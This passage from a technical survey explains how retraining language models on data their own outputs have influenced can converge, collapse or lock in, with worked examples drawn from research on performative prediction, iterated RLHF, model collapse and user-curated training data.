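Hardt uses a different approach that suits cross-entropy much better. A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit. It then applies softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so we can assume that the logits sum to zero.

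Let h_t be the deployed model's logits, and suppose that people choose words with probabilities softmax(s + Bh_t). Here s is the independent component, and the matrix B describes how people's logits respond to the model's. If p is people's distribution in some context, the cross-entropy of a new model with logits h is

$$H(p)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\Vert\,\mathrm{softmax}(h)\big)$$

The entropy H(p) doesn't depend on the new model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, is zero only when the two are equal. The best new model therefore copies people's distribution, and its logits are

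$$h_{t+1}=s+Bh_t$$

This is the running example with many words at once, and it is exact. Retraining converges from every starting point if and only if repeated multiplication by B shrinks every set of logits towards zero. This doesn't require the loss to be convex in the weights or people's response to be weak. B can link different words and contexts, so that what the model writes about one topic affects what people write about another.

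Suppose people choose between three connecting words, with independent logits of 0.6, 0 and −0.6, and each logit responds to the model's logit for the same word with b = 0.5. The stable logits are twice the independent ones.

| | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage without the model | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| Usage at the stable point | 72% | 22% | 7% |

If b is below 1 and the same for every word, the stable probabilities are the independent probabilities raised to the power 1/(1 − b) and rescaled to sum to 1. At b = 0.9, the power is 10 and the first word's share would be 99.8%. So a loop can converge and still greatly exaggerate people's existing preferences.

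The weak point is the assumed shape of people's response. If some writers paste in the model's text and the rest ignore it, people's probabilities are a mixture of two distributions. Their response is then affine (a constant plus a linear term) in the model's probabilities, not in its logits. Hardt also covers some other response curves, as long as the loss uses a matching curve. In all these cases, retraining copies people's response, so whether the loop converges depends on how people respond. In the earlier example, where writers copied the majority spelling, the response was S-shaped and the loop had three fixed points. Nobody has shown that real writers' logits respond affinely to a chatbot's.

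The result also assumes unlimited data. A word that people use once in a million times in some context has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100,000. If the word is absent, an exact fit to the sample would give it a probability of zero and a logit of minus infinity, which the affine formula cannot produce.

Perfect training is another idealisation. Hardt's model can fit every context separately, so it doesn't matter if a deployment makes some contexts more common than others. A real network uses the same weights for all contexts, so its predictions in one depend on how common the others are. Suppose people use a word 20% of the time in letters and 60% of the time in reports, and a limited model can't tell the two apart. It predicts 40% if letters and reports are equally common, but 52% if reports make up 80% of the text. The prediction changes with the mix of letters and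 reports, even though people's usage within each stays the same.

Finally, every context must still appear in the data. If people stop asking a certain kind of question on public forums because they ask a chatbot instead, new crawls contain no examples of how people answer it. The formula then does not constrain the next model's answers, which depend on how the network generalises from other contexts.

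### Small changes in a reward model

Post-training fits the theory less well, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for producing high-scoring answers, not for matching the distribution of what people write. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) applies performative prediction to the reward model, whose scores influence the answers it is later retrained on. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy against it, collecting new judgements and refitting on them would produce the same reward model.

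Wolf and colleagues argue that the map from reward model to answers is generally not ε-sensitive, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. For example, if two answers score 1.00 and 1.01, a policy that only maximises the score always gives the second. If the second score drops by 0.02, the policy always gives the first.

This argument is not a measurement, and it is too strong if taken literally. If the usual penalty for straying from the starting policy is w times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of answer y by exp(R(y)/w) and rescales. For each unit of change in the difference between two answers' scores, their log-odds move by 1/w, and the probability of choosing one over the other moves by at most 1/(4w). This bound is finite, so the penalty does limit sensitivity.

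But the limit can be too high to matter much in practice. Wolf and colleagues used w = 0.0001, which gives a limit of 2,500 per unit of score. A change of 0.001 in the difference between two scores would then change the odds of one answer over the other by a factor of about 22,000. A policy trained for a limited number of steps may stop well short of the optimum and respond less sharply.

The experiments were small. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the policy answered 1,000 instructions, a new reward model learned from preferences between those answers, and the policy trained against that reward model for 6,000 steps. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds. A separate model with 7 billion parameters supplied all the preferences, and its scores also served as the measure of an answer's true quality.

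The gap between the trained reward models and this "gold" model narrowed from round to round, but gains became small after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained after four. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model each round still had positive scores at that distance. Training the reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Gauthier and colleagues likewise found that keeping the full history prevented collapse in their simulations.

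Restarting each round's policy from the original model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Continuing also conflicts with the theory, because a distribution map requires the policy's answers to depend only on the current reward model. Restarting meets this requirement, whereas the answers of a policy that continues from the last one also depend on earlier reward models.

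These experiments don't show how people respond to a model, because the gold model had the same preferences in every round and only the answers it judged changed. Real raters might come to like the style of the chatbots they use, and that change in preferences would be part of the loop too. Four rounds are also too few to establish convergence, and Wolf and colleagues did not measure whether successive reward models approached a fixed point.

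### Performative reinforcement learning

A chatbot also influences what happens later in a conversation. A user may respond to a vague answer by asking again, but may stop asking after growing used to vague answers. Reinforcement learning describes this with states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action. Future rewards count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor g for every step of delay.

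Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let the deployed policy change both the rewards and the transition probabilities. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best one in the environment that it brings about. They describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted, and subtract w/2 times the sum of the squares of these visit measures from the reward. With S states, repeatedly finding the best policy converges if

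$$w>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-g)^4}$$

where ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions. A strong enough penalty therefore always works, as in Hardt's penalised retraining.

The required penalty can be far larger than the reward. With ten states, g = 0.9 and both sensitivities equal to 0.001, w must exceed about 197,000. If there are four actions per state and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty is at least about 247,000, while the total discounted reward is at most 10. The loop would converge, but to a policy that mostly spreads its visits evenly and depends little on the reward. Mandal and colleagues also bound how much reward the penalised solution can lose compared with the best policy in the same environment, and this bound shrinks towards zero as the sensitivities do.

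Much weaker penalties worked in their simulations. In these, a learner steered a figure across a grid, and other agents could override its moves by giving up a little reward. With w = 1, retraining converged when the other agents responded smoothly but not when they responded very abruptly. With a fixed, fairly smooth response, it converged only if the penalty was strong enough, and stronger penalties made it converge faster. The grid had few enough states to list individually. Mandal and colleagues note that a stable policy may not exist when a learner has to generalise across states with a function such as a neural network, as a language model does.

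Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the sensitivity assumption by randomising over past policies. In ordinary performative prediction, such mixtures can be stable for any distribution map. In reinforcement learning, this holds only for local stability, which is weaker than global stability. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would get more reward in the environments that the mixture produces. It is locally stable if no policy looks better when each change of action is judged separately, in the states that the deployed policies visit.

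Mandal shows that a simple algorithm achieves local stability however abruptly the environment responds. In each state, it gradually raises the probability of actions that have earned more, with larger changes in states that it visits often. After T rounds with A actions, the remaining local gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-g)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\ln A}{2T}}$$

Global stability can be impossible. In one of Mandal's examples, the learner must survive a chain of stages and chooses between two actions at each. One action is always safe and the other can fail. The environment determines which is safe, and it always responds so that the deployed policy does worse. Suppose there are ten stages and the unsafe action fails half the time. A learner who mixes the actions almost evenly has about a 75% chance of surviving each stage and about a 5.6% chance of surviving all ten. If each environment arises half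 the time, a policy that always chose the first action would survive the whole chain about 50% of the time.

Yet the near-even mixture can be locally stable, because a change at one stage helps in one environment about as much as it hurts in the other. The learner gains the advantage of always choosing the first action only if it changes every stage together. With a single stage, local and global stability are the same.

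Mandal recovers a form of global stability by assuming that all possible transition probabilities stay within a distance ε_P of some reference. The gap is then at most gε_P/(1 − g)³. At g = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this bound is 9 and the largest possible total reward is 10, so the guarantee rules out very little. Mandal also proves that some gap proportional to ε_P is unavoidable when the learner has limited data, but this lower bound is only about 0.011 for the same values.

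The results are more encouraging for post-training that scores single answers. The next state is then the text so far plus the word the model has chosen, so people can't change the transitions and ε_P is zero. This makes Mandal's mixture globally stable in the limit, no matter how people's judgements respond, as long as they keep asking the same questions. But the algorithm has to handle every possible unfinished answer separately, because each one is a state. In long conversations, the user's replies are part of the transitions, so the harder case applies.

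### Estimating the strength of the loop

Even if the theory fits, a developer needs to know how strong the feedback is. Hardt shows that, in the running example, three successive models are enough to work out b. The second and third models are

$$m_{t+1}=a+b\,m_t,\qquad m_{t+2}=a+b\,m_{t+1}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes a and gives

$$b=\frac{m_{t+2}-m_{t+1}}{m_{t+1}-m_t}$$

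Suppose the models are 0, 1 and 1.6. The changes are 1 and 0.6, so b = 0.6. The first equation then gives a = 1, and the stable model is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. This method works even if the loop is far from its stable point or isn't converging. If the changes were 1 and 1.5, b would be 1.5, and the developer would learn that retraining drifts while the drift was still small. If the loss includes a penalty δ, the developer must multiply the ratio of the changes by 1 + δ to get b.

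The estimate becomes less reliable as the loop settles, because it divides one small change by another. If the last two changes were 0.01 and 0.006, an error of 0.005 in either would make the ratio useless. Most of the information comes from the early rounds, when the model is changing quickly.

Outside drift is a more serious problem. If the independent component changes from a_t to a_{t+1} between the two retrainings, the second change is

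$$m_{t+2}-m_{t+1}=b\,(m_{t+1}-m_t)+(a_{t+1}-a_t)$$

The models 0, 1 and 1.6 then fit any value of b, as the table shows. The last column gives the model the loop would approach without further drift.

| Feedback coefficient b | Change in the independent component | Stable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | +0.3 | 1.86 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | 7 |

In the first row, people ignore the model completely. Their opinions have moved for some other reason, and retraining has followed them.

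More rounds don't necessarily improve the estimate of b. Suppose b = 0.3 and the independent component rises by 0.3 every round. After a first change of 1, the next changes are 0.6, 0.48, 0.444 and 0.433, so the estimates of b are 0.6, 0.8, 0.93 and 0.98. They approach 1 because the model ends up moving at the same steady rate as the population. A developer who knew that the drift was constant could remove it by taking the differences between successive changes. The first two differences are 0.4 and 0.12, and dividing the second by the first gives the correct b of 0.3. But news, fashions and generational change are unlikely to be so regular, and b itself may vary as people become more or less willing to follow a chatbot.

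Successive commercial models also differ in size, training data and training method. If a developer filters web data more strictly or changes the instructions to raters, the next model will differ even if people haven't changed. This has the same effect in the equation as outside drift. Estimating b from a series of released models therefore requires a separate estimate of the effect of the developer's changes.

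An experiment could provide better evidence. Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to two groups and gives the groups models whose opinions differ by 0.1. Outside events affect both groups equally, so the difference between their later average opinions, divided by 0.1, estimates b. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 1, about 20,000 people per group would give this estimate a standard error of 0.1. Large developers have enough users for this. The estimate would probably be too low, though, because people in the two groups read one another's writing and some effects may appear only after the experiment ends.

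In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) also make small deliberate changes to the deployed model to estimate how the data respond. They do this to construct confidence regions for each model in the retraining loop and for the loop's stable point. Ordinary confidence regions are too narrow because an error in one model changes the data that the next model learns from.

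The running example shows the size of the problem. Suppose each retraining uses n people whose opinions have variance σ², and let V_t be the variance of the model's error at round t. Then

$$V_{t+1}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+b^2V_t$$

An ordinary interval accounts only for the first term. After many rounds, the true variance is 1/(1 − b²) times as large. If the errors are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval contains the stable model about 91% of the time at b = 0.5 and only 61% at b = 0.9. More data narrows the interval but doesn't correct its coverage.

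Gao and colleagues derived the corresponding formulas for models with many parameters. They tested their method on synthetic data, on a simulation based on a study of an educational programme, and on a language model system with a router that influences which responses become the router's training data. In all three, ordinary regions had close to the intended coverage for the best model on the current data, but their coverage for the stable model could fall far short.

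Their theory still assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the parameters and that the same model always produces the same distribution. It can therefore describe the uncertainty in a suitable router, but not in the weights of a large language model. It also doesn't allow for outside drift, so even with a correct confidence region, we would still need a way to separate the model's influence from other changes.

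## How much independent human data keeps the loop in place

The strength of people's response is hard to estimate from a series of released models, but in one kind of loop the makeup of the training data determines the strength of the feedback. In that loop, people write part of each training set without any influence from the model, and the latest model generates the rest. The synthetic share u then replaces the feedback coefficient b, so we need to know how large the human share must be to keep the loop in place.

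### A share of fresh human text in every round

Let P* be the human distribution, which gives the probability of each next word in each context. Hardt assumes that P* never changes. If P_t is the deployed model, the next training set has the distribution (1 − u)P* + uP_t. With unlimited data and cross-entropy loss, retraining copies that distribution. Subtracting P* from both sides gives

$$P_{t+1}-P^*=u\,(P_t-P^*)$$

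so each round multiplies the error by u. This is the running example with a = (1 − u)P* and b = u, and its fixed point a/(1 − b) is P* itself. For example, suppose people use a word 30% of the time, the first model uses it 50% of the time, and u = 0.9. The next models use it 48%, 46.2% and 44.6% of the time, and the error halves in about seven rounds.

Any constant human share above zero is therefore eventually enough. The argument applies to each context separately, so an average across contexts can be misleading. If chatbots write nearly all new answers to programming questions and almost no new recipes, errors about programming will last much longer than errors about recipes.

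The human share can also shrink over time. Let h_t = 1 − u_t be the human fraction in round t. After T rounds, the fraction of the original error that remains is the product of the factors 1 − h_t. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the terms log(1 − h_t), each close to −h_t when h_t is small. The error therefore tends to zero if and only if the human fractions add up to infinity or some round uses only human text. For example, if the fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite, and the error after T rounds is 1/(T + 1) of the original. If they shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is only about 0.64, and the error never falls below half its original size.

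### Keeping all the old data

Developers rarely throw away everything they collected for the last model. Hardt also analyses a pool that keeps all past data, assuming that human and synthetic text cover the same contexts in the same proportions. The current model already matches the pool, so adding its own output changes nothing, and only the fresh human text moves the next model. If that text makes up a fraction q_t of the enlarged pool, then

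$$P_{t+1}-P^*=(1-q_t)\,(P_t-P^*)$$

Suppose the developer adds the same amount of data every round, and a fraction f of each addition is fresh human text. After t rounds the newest addition is about 1/t of the pool, so q_t is about f/t. These values sum to about f·ln t over the first t rounds, which grows without limit, so the model still converges to P*. But the error falls only in proportion to t^(−f), so halving it takes 2^(1/f) times as many rounds.

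| Fresh human fraction f | Rounds to halve the error if old data are dropped | Multiple of the rounds so far needed to halve it if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1,024 |
| 0.01 | 69 | about 10³⁰ |

If the initial pool is as large as one addition and f = 0.1, the error takes about 1,500 rounds to halve and about 1.5 million to halve again. By round 1,000, a new batch is a thousandth of the pool and a tenth of the batch is human data, so the round corrects only a ten-thousandth of the remaining error.

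These numbers depend heavily on each round adding the same amount of data. If the pool doubles every round instead, half of it is always new, and the error is multiplied by 1 − f/2 each round. At f = 0.1, the error halves in 14 rounds. Training sets have grown quickly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, cite 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Meta's first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. That growth can't continue forever, and the slow rate applies once it stops.

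### Errors from finite samples

With unlimited data, a model trained only on its own output would never change. Real samples are finite, so each round adds a new error. Suppose the model is the average of n numbers with variance σ², and the previous model generated a fraction u of them. The variance of the model's error follows the rule from the last section with u in place of b, so it settles at 1/(1 − u²) times σ²/n. This multiple is 1.3 at u = 0.5, 5.3 at u = 0.9 and 50 at u = 0.99. At u = 1, the variance rises by σ²/n every round.

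Keeping old data removes this permanent noise, because the sample keeps growing, but it also preserves old mistakes. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyzes this tradeoff for a normal distribution, with a developer who pools human and synthetic samples without knowing which is which. The estimates converge to the truth under a condition like Hardt's. Each new batch's human samples are counted as a fraction of the whole pool at that point, and these fractions must add up to infinity. If all batches are the same size, the human fraction of a batch can shrink like 1/ln t. Shrinking like 1/√t is too fast, although it would be slow enough if the developer dropped old data.

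When the synthetic share u is constant, the squared error of the estimated mean has two sources. Sampling noise contributes an amount that falls as 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, just as it would with purely human data. Old mistakes contribute an amount that falls as N^(−2(1−u)). The slower of the two determines the overall rate, so the squared error falls as 1/N when u is below one half and as N^(−2(1−u)) when u is above one half. At u = 0.9, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and halving the error itself takes about 1,000 times as much, in agreement with Hardt.

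Identifying the human samples therefore helps much more when they are a minority. In Turgeman and Tirer's calculations with a million samples, perfect detection was equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in effective sample size for u between 0.9 and 0.95. When u was below one half, the benefit stayed bounded no matter how large the pool became.

The web may be some way from that threshold. If the synthetic share of newly collected text started at the 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for web pages and kept growing at their latest rate, it would pass one half in late 2029. This is a rough guide at best, because counting pages doesn't measure the synthetic share of text.

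Finite samples do more damage to rare words than to averages. Suppose people use a word once in 1,000 words, and each model learns from a sample of 1,000 words. The word has a 37% chance of being missing from a given sample. If the model copies that sample exactly and later samples are entirely synthetic, the word never comes back. If 100 of the 1,000 words in each later sample are fresh human text, the word has a nearly 10% chance of returning each round.

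### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made this kind of loss widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set. The model first loses rare events (early collapse) and later bears little resemblance to the original distribution, often with much less variety (late collapse). They attribute collapse to three sources of error that compound over generations: finite samples, models too limited to represent the data, and imperfect training.

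If each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the last, the variance provably shrinks to zero eventually. Larger samples slow the shrinkage. With 100 samples per generation, the variance typically halves in about 70 generations, and with a million samples it takes about 700,000.

Their language experiment fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then on successive generations of its own output. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, was 34 after training on the real text. It rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations saw none of that text, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of it. The runs with human text also trained for twice as many passes, so the difference can't be attributed to that text alone. The generated text came from beam search, which looks for highly probable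 continuations and so tends to drop rare wording at every round, even with unlimited data. Ordinary sampling would probably have done less damage.

*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that human data can prevent collapse. It considers retraining on the original human dataset plus output from the latest model. If the best available model fits the human data exactly, each round multiplies a small error by at most u/(1 − 2u), which is below 1 when u is below one third. This condition is cautious, because the exact factor for a fully flexible model is u, but it doesn't require the loss to be convex everywhere. Convergence is guaranteed only if the starting model is already good. With finite samples, the models stay near the best one.

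In their image experiments, training only on synthetic data always led to divergence. One diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, was stable on small photographs of objects even when half the data were synthetic. On faces, it was stable only when the synthetic share was below about a third. The experiments reused the same human images every round, so fresh human data is not always necessary. But a fixed dataset has its own sampling errors, and reusing it can't average them out.

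Gerstgrasser and colleagues then questioned whether new data really replace old data. In a linear model where each generation learns from the last one's noisy outputs, replacing the data makes the squared error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If all data accumulate, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the pool when they arrive. Their noise therefore contributes 1/i² to the squared error, and

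$$1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\tfrac1{16}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

The error never exceeds 1.64 times that of the first model, even though no human data are added after the first round. The error does not shrink either, which matches Hardt's rate when f = 0.

They also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The loss rose over successive rounds when synthetic stories replaced the originals, and stayed level or fell when synthetic stories accumulated alongside the originals. The loss also rose, though more slowly, when a purely synthetic dataset grew at the same rate, so a larger dataset alone didn't explain the difference. Accumulation worked less well for one type of image model, which slowly got worse and stopped generating details such as glasses.

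### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The disagreement continues partly because people define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean an error that grows without limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) notes the lack of an agreed definition and proposes one based on the probability that a single training history ends up far from the truth. This suits language models, since a developer trains one series of models, not the average of many. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, which is plausible if any lasting loss counts as collapse. One round of training on a share u of bad text leaves a fraction u of that text's error in the model, however large the dataset, but this does not imply that the error will grow.

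Researchers also disagree about accumulation. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports results showing that it prevents the error from diverging, but also claims that collapse persists in mixtures of human and synthetic data and that accumulation only delays it. How long collapse takes matters a great deal. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) considers the simplest case, in which each model copies the word frequencies in a finite sample from the previous model. The expected number of rounds until only one word remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. For samples of a million words, that means millions of rounds, so the paper argues that total collapse is virtually no threat at present. Rare words would disappear much sooner, though.

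Some human data may not be enough for accuracy, because they limit how far errors build up over repeated retraining but don't remove them. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that truncation error alone (the error from cutting off the model's noise process at a finite point) makes the model drift away from the true distribution, even with a constant share of fresh data in each round. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the distribution gradually spreads out when only 10% of the data are fresh. In the running example, likewise, an error that every retraining repeats builds up to ten times its size at u = 0.9.

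Turgeman and Tirer experimented with a diffusion model, pooling human and generated images without labels. When fresh human images kept arriving, every later model was better than the first, but the improvement eventually stopped if the synthetic share was high. Without fresh human images, quality never improved, though the loss stayed bounded. Overall, the case for inevitable collapse is weak when developers keep old data and collect new human text, but there is also little reason to ignore the synthetic share.

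### When the human source moves too

The "human" data in these results doesn't have to come from people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues used as "real" data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says explicitly that its "human data" can come from any fixed external distribution. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another, and finds that a model can avoid collapse on purely synthetic data if the data trace back only to stable sources. These theorems require reference data from a source that the deployed model does not influence, and people who use chatbots may not be such a source.

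Suppose people's average opinion starts at h₀ and the model's at m₀. Each round, people move a fraction r of the way towards the model, and nothing pulls them back. The developer then collects their new text and mixes it with a share u of the old model's output:

$$h_{t+1}=h_t+r\,(m_t-h_t),\qquad m_{t+1}=(1-u)\,h_{t+1}+u\,m_t$$

After people move, the gap between them and the old model is 1 − r times what it was. Retraining then leaves a fraction u of that, so the gap shrinks by a factor of u(1 − r) each round. People move by r times the gap in every round, and adding up these moves gives their total shift:

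$$r\,(m_0-h_0)\left[1+u(1-r)+u^2(1-r)^2+\dots\right]=\frac{r}{1-u(1-r)}\,(m_0-h_0)$$

With u = 0.5 and r = 0.1, if the population starts at 0 and the model at 1, the population moves to 0.1, then 0.145, then 0.165, and ends at 0.18. The model falls to the same value.

| Synthetic share u | Gap remaining after each round | People's permanent shift, as a share of the initial gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
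| 0.5 | 45% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 89% | 92% |

The loop converges in every row, but never to where people started. Even if the developer removes all synthetic text, people end up 10% of the way to the first model, because they had already moved toward it when the developer collected their writing. Collecting the text just before they move changes the 18% to 17%.

Any state in which people and the model agree is a fixed point here, so nothing corrects past errors. If each retraining also adds a small bias c, perhaps a stylistic habit from post-training, people eventually drift by 0.18c every round, with no limit on the total. With a fixed human source, the same bias would shift the model by only 2c in total.

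A weak pull towards the old opinion, h₀, changes the long-run result. If people also move 1% of the way back to h₀ each round, the shift halves about every 76 rounds and eventually disappears. The developer can supply the pull instead by adding text from before the first model to each training set. If that text makes up 10% of the set, with synthetic text still at 50% and current human text at 40%, the shift halves about every 37 rounds. Wei and colleagues prove that reference data can also give a single final outcome when users' tastes shift, as the next section explains.

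### How to show that data are uninfluenced

A good fit between model and data doesn't show that the data is independent of the model, because a stable model is always the best fit for the data it helped produce. In the example above, the final model matches people's writing exactly, but only because both have changed from where they started.

Detectors of machine text address the narrower problem of whether a model wrote the text. Even imperfect detectors can help. Suppose 90% of a collection is synthetic, and a detector removes 90% of the synthetic texts and wrongly removes 5% of the human ones. The synthetic share falls from 90% to just under 49%, which is enough to cross Turgeman and Tirer's threshold. But the human texts that the detector removes are probably the ones that sound most like a chatbot, so the remaining sample would misrepresent how people write.

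*SynthSentry* (2026) tries to detect contamination in language model training data. It notes that the collapse studies it surveys don't show developers how to tell whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. It looks for changes in the tail of the distribution, because earlier theory suggests that recursive training cuts off rare events instead of weakening everything equally. A missing tail is only indirect evidence, since a collection can also lack rare words because it covers few topics.

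None of these methods covers people who write unaided but have been influenced by a chatbot. Paying people to write under supervision doesn't either, because it shows who wrote the text but not what influenced them. Only a comparison, such as the randomised experiment from the last section, can reveal that influence.

The simplest proof that text is independent of a chatbot is that an archive stored it before the chatbot's release. An old date on the page isn't enough, because someone may have edited the page since. Archived text becomes outdated, though, and a developer who relies on it heavily would pull the model, and perhaps its users, back towards the time when people wrote it.

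## Users who choose the training data and whose tastes shift

In the last section's mixtures, the generated text was a representative sample of the model's output, so a steady supply of independent human text eventually brought the model back to the human distribution. On many platforms, users instead choose which outputs are kept, and the next model is trained on those. This moves the model towards what users like, which may itself depend on earlier models.

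### Selection when tastes stay fixed

Users of image generators already choose training data. Midjourney shows four pictures for each prompt, and the user asks for a larger version of one. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models such choices by giving every output x a fixed reward R(x). A user who sees K outputs picks x with probability proportional to e^R(x), and the next model copies the distribution of the picks.

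Suppose a chatbot gives a flattering answer half the time and a critical one otherwise. Users see two answers, and when they see one of each kind, they pick the flattering one 60% of the time. If the model's share of flattering answers is p, their share among the picks is

$$p^2+2p(1-p)\times0.6=p\,(1.2-0.2p)$$

The share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 55%, 60% and 65% in the first three rounds, and reaches 89% after ten and almost 99% after twenty. Users never wanted flattery 99% of the time, but each round applies their mild preference again to answers that earlier rounds had already selected.

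Ferbach and colleagues prove that this happens in general. In each round, the average of e^R rises by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^R, divided by the largest possible value of e^R. The average therefore keeps rising as long as some outputs have higher rewards than others. In the end, the model produces only the best-liked outputs among those that the first model could produce. If several are equally well liked, they keep their original proportions to one another.

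When K is very large, t rounds of this process give the same model as the ideal result of RLHF with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. This penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and after ten rounds its effective weight is a tenth of what it was after one, even though nobody has changed a setting.

Reference data limits the effect but doesn't cancel it. In the example, if half of each training set comes from a source where half the answers are flattering, the model settles at 55%. If only a tenth does, it settles at 79%. Whatever the rewards, picking one of K outputs can multiply an output's share by at most K. So if the first model matches the reference data and u is below 1/K, no output can exceed (1 − u)/(1 − uK) times its share of the reference data. With four options, this limit is 1.5 times when u = 0.1, and the bound doesn't apply when u is above a quarter.

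The same paper reports experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the reward was the probability a classifier gave that a picture showed an airplane, the model collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. A reward based on the classifier's confidence in any class also made the class proportions increasingly unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. With u = 1/3, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose before levelling off.

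All this assumes that users' picks reflect what people want. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the people who rated one widely used image collection mostly came from Western, educated and rich societies. Some users may also pick dishonestly. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data failed to protect a CIFAR-10 model against manipulated picks.

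### Tastes that follow the model

Wei and colleagues let the reward change from round to round. Each output x has a vector of features φ(x), scaled to length 1, which might describe its topic or tone. A second vector w_t, with length at most 1, describes users' taste at round t. The reward is the inner product ⟨w_t, φ(x)⟩, which runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when an output's features point in the direction of users' taste.

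Each round has three steps. Users see K outputs of the current model p_t and pick one of them according to

$$\Pr(\text{pick }x_k)=\frac{e^{\tau\langle w_t,\varphi(x_k)\rangle}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\tau\langle w_t,\varphi(x_j)\rangle}}$$

The sharpness τ measures how closely their picks follow their taste. At τ = 0 they pick at random. The developer then mixes the picks with reference data and trains the next model on the result:

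$$p_{t+1}(x)=(1-u)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)+u\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

Here H_t(x) is the average factor by which selection multiplies the share of x. Finally, users' taste moves a fraction r of the way towards the average features of the new model's output:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-r)\,w_t+r\sum_x p_{t+1}(x)\,\varphi(x)$$

This setup differs from alignment collapse, described in an earlier section, where the judges' standards stayed fixed and only the reward model changed. The setup also represents the whole population as one user with one taste.

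### Lock-in without reference data

Suppose u = 1, so the developer trains only on the outputs users pick. If the model always gives the same output and users' taste matches it exactly, neither the model nor their taste can change, because users have nothing else to pick and see nothing that would alter their taste. Wei and colleagues show that every output has an equilibrium of this kind, so a platform with ten kinds of output has at least ten equilibria.

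Mixed equilibria also exist, because selection changes nothing when users like all the available outputs equally. But these equilibria can be unstable. For example, a model might use style A for 51% of its answers and style B for the rest, where the two styles have unrelated features and users at first have no preference between them. With τ = 5, r = 0.1 and many options to pick from, the first round leaves A's share at 51% but moves users' taste slightly towards A. The share reaches 66% after eight rounds, 83% after ten and 97% after twelve. If A had started at 49%, B would have taken over. With fixed tastes, A's share would have stayed at 51%.

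This is lock-in, because a small accident in the first model determined the outcome. A developer could not detect it from users' ratings, since the reward at each single-output equilibrium is 1, the highest possible score. If a model produced ten unrelated kinds of output equally often and users' taste had adapted to that mixture, every output would have a reward of only 0.1. A developer who judged models by current ratings would therefore prefer any of the collapsed models to the varied one. Carroll and colleagues' problem of choosing between a person's old and new preferences arises here in a simple form, since users may have disliked the winning style before the loop began.

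Wei and colleagues also prove a theorem about how a loop locks in. Let Δ be the smallest reward advantage that output x has over any other output when users' taste matches x exactly. Suppose that the initial taste is within Δ/4 of φ(x), and that x already has a share of at least 1 − κ, where κ must be below ½, below Δ/8 and below 1 − ρ. Then the combined share of all the other outputs shrinks each round by at least the factor ρ/(1 − κ), where

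$$\rho=1-\frac{(1-e^{-\tau\Delta/2})(K-1)}{e^{2\tau}+K-1}$$

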